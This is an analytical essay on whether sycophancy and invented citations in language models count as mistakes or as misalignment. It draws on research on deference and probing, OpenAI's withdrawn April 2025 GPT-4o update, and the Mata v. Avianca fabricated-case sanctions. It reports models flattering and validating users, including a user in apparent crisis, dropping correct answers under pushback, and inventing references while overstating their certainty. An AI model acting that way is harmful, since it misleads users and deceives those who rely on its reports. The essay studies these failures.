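It is even less certain that the pull is towards approval. A base model that follows a professor's claim in a prompt has no one whose approval it could seek, and OLMo 3 became more compliant without being rewarded for agreement. Sharma and colleagues' feedback test fits "approval-seeking" better, because "I wrote this" is no evidence of a poem's quality. "Tends to give way to the user" describes most of the evidence more accurately than "seeks approval", and it makes the doctor a less exact comparison.

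One objection is that a tendency is not knowledge. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos light errs systematically, and in a direction its owner likes, without knowing it. Defenders of the argument can reply that a scale cannot give the right reading, whereas these models often give the right answer when nobody pushes them. They can add that asking about knowledge was meant to separate harms that better information would prevent from harms that need a change in what training rewards, and that sycophancy is the second kind. This is a reasonable case for changing the criterion, but it does not show that the model agreed knowingly, so the objection succeeds on the narrow reading. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, training shifts behaviour little when the original model almost never agrees with the false claim, and most when the model was already divided about how to reply. Some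 of that division may be ignorance, which gives the objection some support.

Others would blame the developer, who chose the raters and rewarded whatever they liked. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, so checking whether they agree won't remove it. Automated raters can have the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write a scoring guide for "social harmony", and the guide rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on guides for 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. In line with its reward, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than one trained on guides that prioritised the opposite values.

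But whose fault a tendency is doesn't settle what kind of failure it is. If a developer's training error ruled out misalignment, hardly any misalignment would remain, since models acquire most unwanted tendencies through training that their developers designed. The criterion is whether the harm went against the developer's intent, and ratings record that intent imperfectly. OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 GPT-4o update suggests that a developer can reject what its own training produced. This reply fails if the developer wants the agreement. Yang and colleagues point out that developers tend to benefit when sycophantic models increase engagement, and a company that knowingly accepted flattery for that reason could not say the model had acted against its intent.

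The hardest objection to answer is that some deference is desirable. Users are often right when they disagree with a model, so one that never changed its answer would be worse than one that sometimes gives in. Much of the agreement that raters rewarded was with people who were correct, so a high rate of agreement can't by itself count as misalignment.

Developers, though, want a model's deference to depend on how likely the user is to be right and how sure the model was. Yao and colleagues ranked correct answers by how strongly each model preferred them to the alternative the user would later suggest, and then had the user reply "I think the answer is X". OLMo 2 switched to the wrong answer on every question in the fifth it had been surest about, and Mistral and Llama 3.1 did so on nearly all of theirs. Qwen2.5 switched on almost all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of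 its most certain ones, which looks much more like weighing an objection. The wish for some deference could excuse much of Qwen2.5's behaviour, but not that of a model that abandons its surest answers as readily as its guesses.

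## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave far more detail on 2 May. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

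Users had already posted examples of sycophantic replies, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected several. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and the model replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user reported that after an hour of conversation the model insisted they were a divine messenger. These are users' own reports, and OpenAI published no figure for how often such replies occurred.

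OpenAI said that the model had flattered users, and had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Little of this resembles agreeing with a user's factual error, such as the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

### How the reward changed

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models by reinforcement learning, with reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave). The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

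To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply one point below a frank one, and the thumbs data scores it two points above. If the thumbs data carries 20% of the weight, the flattering reply loses, because $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 2 = -0.4$. At 30% it still loses, by 0.1. At 40% it wins by 0.2, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. Two changes that each moved ten points of weight to the thumbs data would therefore pass if OpenAI tested them separately but fail if it tested them together.

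Unlike the crowd-worker ratings in most research on sycophancy, a thumbs-up comes from the person the reply has just flattered.

The new reward signal may not be the whole cause. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote on X that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. If so, some of the flattery came from OpenAI's own instructions. OpenAI does not report in either post that it trained the same model without the thumbs signal, which would have separated these causes.

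### What OpenAI saw before the release

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small share of users. OpenAI's safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users, and those for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress and did not block a launch. No deployment test measured sycophancy.

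OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them found that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted its metrics over their impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. These measures rewarded the same immediate approval as the new training signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to score well. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, considers the biggest failure to be the decision to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. He calls the incident an "AI personality bug" and compares OpenAI's account to the report engineers write after an outage.

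*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, makes the warning sound more specific. Four employees said that users were more likely to return daily to the version that won the A/B test, known internally as HH. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and validate the user. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

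OpenAI's account is milder. OpenAI says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI means only that nobody had asked testers to look for sycophancy, but they conflict if it means that nobody had connected the problem with this version before the launch.

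### Whether praise has a standard to breach

The April replies are harder to judge on the narrow reading than the Sydney reply, because a truth probe would have little to detect in most of them. "I'm proud of you" isn't a claim about the world, and "has potential", the model's verdict on a user's joke proposal for a soggy cereal cafe, is too vague to be plainly false. Some replies did make claims that a probe might in principle mark as false, such as that a user was a messenger from God.

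Praise can still be undeserved, and a model might represent a business plan as poor while calling it brilliant. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, tried to measure when praise is excessive. They score how much praise a reply contains, $P$, by adding up the intensity of each sentence that praises the user. They then estimate how much praise the situation warrants:

$$W = \alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1 (V - E)\big)$$

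Here $V$ is the quality of the user's contribution, $E$ is the quality expected from that user, and $\sigma$ is a function that levels off at both ends, so even a superb answer earns limited praise. Any praise above $W$ counts as sycophantic. By this test, it is sycophantic to praise an engineer for simple arithmetic but not a five-year-old. The researchers calculate this separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, and fit the remaining numbers to human judgements.

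The people making those judgements did not always agree. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two researchers who labelled replies as excessive or warranted scored 0.74. Two experienced schoolteachers who had not seen the guidelines scored 0.58 with each other and averaged 0.45 with the researchers. These scores are well above chance, so people can recognise excessive praise, but there is much more room for dispute than over a fact such as the capital of Australia. Vennemeyer and colleagues accept that no value-free threshold exists and that cultures and settings may reasonably differ.

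Their results on newer models suggest that the problem continued after the April update. Human annotators found excessive praise in 49.6% of GPT-5.4's replies on moral reasoning but only 1.0% of its replies on chemistry. Praise also depended only weakly on merit. Between the tenth of cases that warranted the least praise and the tenth that warranted the most, the estimated amount warranted rose about 200-fold, from 0.04 to 8.12, while GPT-5.4's praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87.

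These figures fit a model that cannot tell good work from bad in subjects without checkable answers, but they also fit one that can tell and praises anyway. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to find an internal signal that tracks the quality of the user's work and check whether it stays low while the model praises poor work.

### Praise and opinion inside the network

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) examined whether agreement and praise share an internal mechanism. They used arithmetic problems and simple factual questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. They varied whether the user's claim was right and whether the reply praised the user, then derived separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise.

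In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a correct user and agreeing with a wrong one were almost the same (cosine similarity about 0.99). By layer 25 they were nearly at right angles (0.07). The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. Adding it to the activations changed the rate of praise by 9.3 points on average across layers, and the rate of either kind of agreement by at most 0.4. The effects were less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where praise changed by 38.8 points and the more affected kind of agreement by 7.9.

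This matters for testing as well as for classification. A developer could train a model to stop agreeing with false claims without reducing its flattery. The update might have passed a standard test of factual agreement if OpenAI had run one in April.

The study provides less evidence on whether a model registers flattery as a fault. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not divide praise into deserved and undeserved, so their direction only separates replies that praise from replies that don't. It would presumably respond to a teacher's fair compliment as well. The comparison between genuine and sycophantic agreement comes closer to the evidence required for the narrow reading. However, Qwen3-30B almost never agreed with a wrong user on these questions unless the researchers steered it, so they probably constructed the examples of sycophantic agreement themselves. A model that responds differently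 to "18 − 12 = 5" in a supplied reply has not necessarily registered an error that it made itself.

Much of what GPT-4o validated was opinion. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares sycophancy about opinions with sycophancy about facts. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it and the user pushes back. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong view, the assistant takes a neutral stance and the user pushes back. The model counts as sycophantic if it then gives in. The researchers trained probes on one type of conversation to detect when the model gives in, then tested them on the other type, where guessing would again score 0.5.

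| Model | Trained and tested on facts | Trained on facts, tested on opinions | Trained and tested on opinions | Trained on opinions, tested on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In Gemma the two kinds of sycophancy look much alike. Their steering directions have a cosine similarity of 0.84, and steering with either one changes both behaviours. In Llama the similarity is −0.11, and steering with one type's direction affects the other type much less. The Llama result, unlike the Gemma result, resembles Pandey's finding that agreement on opinions and agreement on facts lie in nearly perpendicular directions. Baez and colleagues warn that any subtle differences remaining between their two sets of conversations could make the representations look more distinct than they are.

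Evidence about factual agreement may therefore carry over to opinions in one model but not another, and neither study includes GPT-4o. In the opinion conversations, the model also had an earlier position to abandon, which it lacked in many of the April exchanges. When a user announces a plan and the model praises it immediately, no earlier answer shows that the model would otherwise have judged the plan differently.

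### The case for misalignment

On the broad reading, the incident is misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* counts an incorrect reward function among the intrinsic reasons for harm, meaning causes that lie in the model or its training, and OpenAI's explanation describes such a function. The behaviour also went against OpenAI's written intent in the Model Spec, which tells models not to be sycophantic and to act as a sounding board for users' ideas rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

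This classification has the advantage of not depending on the model's inner state, which nobody outside OpenAI can examine. It also identifies a cause that developers can change. But it defines "knowingly" very broadly: the model would count as knowing even if it never represented the flattery as false, undeserved or unwanted.

OpenAI's first post contains a hint that the model knew its praise was undeserved. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", and a disingenuous speaker does not believe what they are saying. But OpenAI gave no evidence of what the model privately thought, and it did not use "disingenuous" in its longer account. It may have meant only that the praise sounded insincere.

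### The case for a mistake

The argument for calling this a mistake is that the model did not know it was doing anything wrong. As with agreement, training may have led it to represent warm validation as what its developer wanted, and if McLaughlin is right, its system message also pushed it in an unwelcome direction.

The written rule is the main difficulty for this argument. OpenAI says it teaches its models to apply the principles in the Model Spec, so the model probably had some representation of a standard that its replies broke. Someone could have tested this by showing HH its own replies and asking whether they complied. If it had reliably answered no, that would have shown it had a standard. This test would have the same limitation as the neutral question about Canberra.

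Missing information explains some of the harm. Google DeepMind's paper gives a joke at a funeral as an example of a mistake, because the model was not told about its surroundings. A model that encourages a user's exciting new project may likewise have no way to know that the user is in a manic episode. But missing information does not explain the reply to the user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals, because that user had told the model both facts.

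The narrow reading provisionally favours treating the replies that only praised or encouraged users as mistakes, because nobody has shown that GPT-4o represented its praise as undeserved or unwanted. The claim about a divine messenger is a better candidate for misalignment, since a model could represent it as false, but no published measurement covers that reply either.

### What the company knew

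Whatever HH represented, people at OpenAI had reason to worry before the launch. They had discussed the risk, and their testers had noticed something wrong. OpenAI had no test that could have settled the matter, though Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This supports classifying the incident as a failure of OpenAI's release process. Such a failure explains why a flattering model reached a service with 500 million weekly users, but not why the model flattered them or whether it was misaligned.

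The company's conduct does affect the other half of the criterion, the developer's intent. OpenAI's Model Spec forbade flattery, while its product team measured how often people came back, and HH did well on that measure. When the rule and the measure conflicted, the company released HH. It could still reasonably say that it had not wanted the flattery, because it did not yet understand how bad the flattery was.

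That defence is weaker for GG, the late-March update that OpenAI restored. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding, so from then on the company was knowingly accepting some sycophancy. If an accepted side effect no longer counts as "against the developer's intent", GG's flattery stopped being misalignment when OpenAI accepted it, even though the model had not changed. It seems more sensible to judge intent by the published rules, which stayed the same.

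OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment, give spot checks more weight, consider letting volunteers try some models early, and explain known limitations with each update. Its first post had said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These measures are consistent with a process failure, though giving more weight to long-term satisfaction also addresses the reward used in training. In October 2025, after the less validating GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% rise in daily users by the end of the year.

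State officials have since classified the harm without asking what the model knew. In December 2025, the Iowa Attorney General (2025) and counterparts from other states and territories wrote to OpenAI and twelve other companies. Citing OpenAI's post, they accepted that giving too much weight to short-term feedback can make models sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". They still called sycophantic outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate users, and warned that the companies might be breaking laws against defective products and deceptive practices. They asked for tests before release, recalls where companies cannot stop dangerous outputs, and the separation of revenue goals from safety decisions.

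By November 2025 OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and the *New York Times* had found nearly 50 cases of people in mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases cannot all be attributed to the April update, because the updated version, HH, was the default for only a few days, while the conversations the *Times* investigated ran through the spring and summer. GG or other versions may have caused some of the harm.

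### What is not public

OpenAI has not published the weights it gave its reward signals, a full description of the primary signal, or the scores from its offline evaluations and A/B test. Georgetown Law's open questions also include who approved the release, what performance the company required for deployment, and what its internal messages showed about the risk. Georgetown Law found no independent check of the corrections OpenAI promised.

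Even less is known about the model itself, though OpenAI has tools to study it. In separate work on misalignment, OpenAI examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a way to compare a model's features before and after a problematic round of training. Comparing GG and HH this way could show whether the April training strengthened a feature for flattery, and whether any feature for poor work or forbidden replies remained active while HH praised people. OpenAI doesn't mention making that comparison in either of its posts, and outsiders cannot make it without the weights of both versions.

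## Invented citations and the model's own uncertainty

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten invented decisions in the case. Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned both lawyers and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". According to the primer *Language Models* (2023), the lawyers said they had not understood that ChatGPT was not a search engine.

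Much of GPT-4o's praise in April 2025 was too vague to be plainly false. A legal citation is easier to judge, because the decision it names either exists or doesn't, and no developer wants a model to invent one for a court. The harm and the developer's intent are therefore clear, but it remains an open question whether anything in the model registered that the decisions were not real.

### How often courts find them

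Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, adds a case when a court or tribunal finds or implies that someone relied on material an AI invented, though he also includes a few in which AI use is only alleged. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had put the total at about 712, with about 90% of those decisions dating from 2025.

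The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but part of the fall may only reflect a delay in recording cases. Bloomberg's total and the four quarterly figures add up to 2,102, which is 232 short of 2,334, so some cases probably reach the database late and the counts for the most recent quarters may still grow.

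The total is also a minimum. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that many invented citations go unnoticed and that judges don't mention all the ones they notice. It adds that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely appear where Charlotin could easily find them. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". Nobody can turn his count into a rate without knowing how many filings AI helped to write.

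Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but some involve lawyers and officials. In 2025 the lawyers for Mike Lindell, MyPillow's chief executive, had to pay $3,000 each, and in March 2026 a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on four invented decisions and an invented scholarly work. In May, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), a separate count by the barrister Matthew Lee, reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October 2026.

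Tools that fetch documents before answering reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate for such legal research tools at 17% to 33%.

### How a model writes a reference it has never seen

A language model without a search tool does not look up citations. *Language Models* explains that training leaves patterns of the text in the model's weights, not an exact copy. When a lawyer asks for court decisions that support an argument, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one, usually among the most likely.

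If a decision appeared often in the training text, the model gives the right continuation a high probability once the first party's name appears. If the model has learned no decision on the point, it has still learned the format: one party, "v.", another party, a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes Charlotin saying that citations always look alike, so a model can easily fill in the template. Without a real decision to draw on, the model can predict what kind of item comes next, but its probabilities are spread over many possible items of that kind. It picks a surname that suits the dispute and continues from it. Each later part fits the earlier ones, but no step checks the result against a list of real decisions.

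Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model forms a case name by pairing one of 50 surnames with one of 20 airlines, and that all 1,000 pairs are equally plausible. If ten of them belong to real decisions, the model invents a case 99% of the time. The same procedure produces a correct citation when the training text has left a strong enough trace, so the procedure itself doesn't distinguish invented citations from real ones.

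Models invent scholarly references in the same way, and researchers can check these easily by searching for the title. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked six models for five existing references on each of 200 computer-science topics, or 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact phrase returned nothing. Four computer scientists who checked 100 of GPT-4's titles agreed with the search on at least 99. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and GPT-3 73.6%. Many of the invented titles combined real ones. For example, "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" could have come from one real title about grid computing and another about access control in the cloud.

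### Asking three times who wrote it

These rates belong to models of 2023, but the study is still the clearest demonstration that a model's own answers can expose its inventions. Agrawal and colleagues borrowed the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. They asked the same model, in three independent sessions, who wrote a given reference. They then had the model estimate how far each pair of author lists overlapped, from 0 to 100%, and averaged the three results:

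$$\text{score} = \frac{o_{12} + o_{13} + o_{23}}{3}$$

A model that has learned who wrote a paper should give the same names each time. If it hasn't, it draws names from many plausible researchers, and they will probably differ between sessions.

| Title | Authors given in three sessions | Overlaps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey* | Braverman, Garg, Pankratov and Weinstein; Gelles, Moitra and Sahai; Rao and Yehudayoff | 0, 0, 0 | 0% |
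| *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization* | Tukey; Tukey; somebody else | 100, 0, 0 | 33% |
| *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* | Hillier and Lieberman, three times | 100, 100, 100 | 100% |

The names come from examples in the paper, and the second row assumes that the odd answer shared no author with the other two. With a cut-off of 50%, the check flags the first two titles but passes the third, which is also invented. Hillier and Lieberman wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, and GPT-4 attributed the invented title to them every time. An invented title that resembles a famous one can therefore pass because the model has learned who wrote the famous one.

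Agrawal and colleagues also asked the model directly whether a reference exists and counted the yes answers in ten attempts. For GPT-4, the chance that a randomly chosen real reference scored higher than a randomly chosen invented one was 0.887 with the best direct question and 0.878 with the question about authors. A check this good could, for example, catch 80% of the inventions while discarding 20% of the real references. That would leave 426 real and 94 invented titles out of GPT-4's 1,000, reducing the share of inventions from 47% to 18%. The checks worked badly on the smallest model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters.

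Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model "can be said to 'know'" when it invents references. Their evidence from the author question doesn't establish this. Someone who gives three different answers on three different days evidently doesn't know the answer, but may never have noticed that they don't know it. GPT-4's answers to the direct question are better evidence, because "no, that paper does not exist" is at least a judgment about the reference. But that judgment came in a separate conversation, and it has the same weakness as the neutral question about Australia's capital. It also came after the title was complete, whereas a model choosing the first word of an invented title has no title yet to find unfamiliar.

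### Signals that a name is unfamiliar

Some of the missing evidence comes from inside the networks. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activations that separate people, films and other entities the model can recall facts about from ones it cannot. Changing these directions changes whether the chat model refuses to answer. The directions also disrupt the attention heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the place where the answer appears. Because the autoencoders were trained on the base model, Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training took over an existing mechanism.

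*Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) had reached a similar result with probes. Its researchers asked each question several times and labelled it "known" if every answer was right and "unknown" if every answer was wrong. Probes on the hidden states (the activations passed between layers) predicted the label accurately from the middle layers onwards. Questions with mixed results fit neither label, and they are presumably the hardest to read from the hidden states.

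In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) compared several ways to predict whether an answer was wrong. They tested three models with seven to twelve billion parameters on trivia and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about falsehoods people commonly repeat. As before, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Questions | Asking the model if its answer is correct | Average probability of the answer's tokens | Best probe on hidden states |
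|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9B | TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Gemma3-12B | TruthfulQA | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Fanar1-9B | Trivia | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trivia | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Gemma3-12B | Trivia | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

On trivia, the hidden states add little information about reliability beyond what the output probabilities provide. On common falsehoods they add a lot, which suggests that the network contains some information about reliability that does not reach the answer. The probe may also have learned which kinds of question models tend to get wrong, which would give it a good score without assessing the particular answer. The column showing the model's judgments of itself matters most for "knowingly", because it is worse than the best probe in every row. If a classifier can find a signal in the activations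 that the model's replies don't reflect, the signal exists, but it is odd to say that the model *knew* what the signal indicates.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at errors on questions that the models could answer. They sampled 15 answers to each question, then gave the models a passage that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten to be plausible but wrong. On many questions that the models had mostly answered correctly, the answers became mostly wrong and the measured uncertainty fell. One model, told that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, named him as president. The prompt told the models to answer strictly from the passages, so they were following instructions, even though the result looks like confabulation despite knowledge. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work by Orgad and colleagues that separates errors where a model lacks the answer from errors where it encodes the answer but fails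 to express it. The second kind would come closer to being made knowingly.

### Errors that look like memory

The detectors above assume that a wrong answer comes from a different internal process than a right one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* with 12,293 factual prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Llama-3-8B completed 3,506 of them correctly. To sort the errors, they blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to the position where the answer appears, and measured how much the output probabilities shifted. An error counted as an "associated hallucination" if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and as an "unassociated hallucination" otherwise.

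A model makes an associated error when it completes the Obama prompt with "Chicago", because the name Obama is strongly linked to Chicago in the training text. It makes an unassociated error when it has no information about a Brenda Johnston and gives her birthplace as Portland. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

The unassociated errors were easy to detect. Their activations clustered together in the later layers, and their probabilities spread over many possible answers. A probe distinguished them from correct answers with a score of 0.93. For associated errors, the same kind of probe scored 0.69, and the probability of the answer scored 0.49, no better than chance. After the model was trained to refuse on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors. It also refused 29.5%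 of the questions it had been getting right. Training on associated errors raised the refusal rate for questions of that kind only to 33%.

These results fit Ferrando and colleagues' directions well. A signal that the model recognises "Barack Obama" is correct even if the model has his birthplace wrong. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia readers, 52% of Llama's answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. So about one in five of the answers that ran through ordinary recall was wrong (14 out of 66), and little inside the network distinguished those errors from the correct answers.

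Some of that resemblance follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors, since the associated group contains only errors that depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does. They acknowledge this for the attention results and note that interventions on other parts of the network gave consistent results. They also moderated their claim. The first version, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know*, concluded that models "do not encode truthfulness" internally, while their July 2026 version says that hidden states "primarily reflect" recall. The later wording is the right one, because probes still detect a weak signal, at 0.69.

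Cheang and colleagues used short completions, so the same split may not hold for legal briefs. Charlotin's database records both fabricated cases and false quotes. My guess is that a decision between two invented parties resembles the Brenda Johnston error, and a false quotation from a real, much-cited decision resembles the Chicago error. If so, the false quotations would be harder to detect from the model's internal states.

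### Unsure is not the same as false

Suppose an unfamiliarity signal is active while a model writes out an invented decision. On the narrow reading, the model must have represented the claim as *false*, so uncertainty is not enough. A witness who isn't sure what colour a car was and answers "blue" has not said anything she believes to be untrue.

The gap between having no idea and recognizing that a claim is false narrows as the claim gets more specific. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 200 page numbers, each has a 0.5% chance of being right by the model's own estimate, so whichever one it prints is 99.5% likely to be wrong. This applies to unassociated errors because their probabilities are widely spread. On this argument, a model that registers that it has no idea also registers that any particular detail is almost certainly false.

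The argument depends on treating token probabilities as degrees of belief, and they are forecasts of text. A model that knows an author perfectly well may still divide its probability between "J. Smith" and "John Smith". Somebody also has to draw the inference from "there are many candidates" to "this one is probably wrong", and there is no evidence that a network draws it while it writes. (Whether such a signal amounts to a belief at all is a further question, and Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements apply to it as they do to truth signals.)

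The second and better argument is that an invented citation can misrepresent the model's own uncertainty. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) treats recognising what one doesn't know as part of honesty, because it lets a model say so. Readers take an unqualified citation to mean that the decision can be found and that the writer has some reason to think so. If the network has marked the name as unfamiliar, the citation misstates the model's own position, whether or not the decision exists. In the airline example, the one name in a hundred that happens to be real would be just as misleading about the model's grounds. This misstatement also causes much of the harm, because a lawyer who reads "I'm not sure that this case exists" has an obvious reason to check it.

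Chat models decline to answer some questions about unfamiliar names, and the directions that Ferrando and colleagues found help control when they do. This weakens the objection that plain sentences make no claim about certainty, and that models' flat tone may be only a habit learned from their training text. Training that rewards a guess over "I don't know" may explain why models give an unhedged answer instead of declining, but it doesn't make that answer an accurate report of the model's uncertainty.

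A stronger objection is that a model cannot misreport a state that its replies cannot draw on. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the models' self-judgements were often barely better than chance, so the objection is strong for models of that size. It is weaker for GPT-4, which could often tell an invented title from a real one when asked directly. The claim that a model misstates its certainty therefore gets stronger as models get better at judging themselves. A better model could invent fewer citations, but each one would be harder to excuse as a mistake.

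The unfamiliarity signal can respond only to a name already in the text, so it may be absent when the model invents the name. It could appear just afterward, as the model supplies a court, a date and a summary of the ruling. To find out, researchers would need to measure the signal at the invented name, then strengthen it and see whether the model stops or adds a warning. Zhou and colleagues mention classifiers that Obeso and colleagues trained on named-entity tokens, which would work for the measurement.

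### Filing each kind

| What the model did | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a reference, with no sign inside the network that it was unfamiliar | Mistake | Misalignment |
| Invented a reference, or went on describing one, while an internal signal marked it as unfamiliar | Mistake about the reference; possibly misalignment about its own certainty | Misalignment |
| Attached a false quotation, title or author to something real because the two were strongly associated | Mistake | Misalignment |
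| Repeated a falsehood from a document it had instructions to rely on | Mistake | Mistake |

On the broad reading, the first three rows are classified the same way, because the cause of an invented citation is in the model's weights and the training that produced them. The last row is different because the false document comes from outside the model, and nobody told the model it was false. If a model abandoned a correct answer for a false document's claim without being instructed to rely on the document, part of the cause would be its own readiness to defer, and that would count as misalignment on the broad reading.

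The narrow reading separates the rows, but it requires a measurement that nobody had for the ten decisions in *Mata v. Avianca*. Published experiments suggest that invented decisions with unknown parties are the most likely to belong in the second row, because models of several sizes contain signals of unfamiliarity. The case for calling them misalignment rests on the claim about certainty, which is narrower than the claim that ChatGPT knew the decisions were fake. For false quotations from real decisions, there is little evidence to support the narrow reading, so mistake is the reasonable classification.

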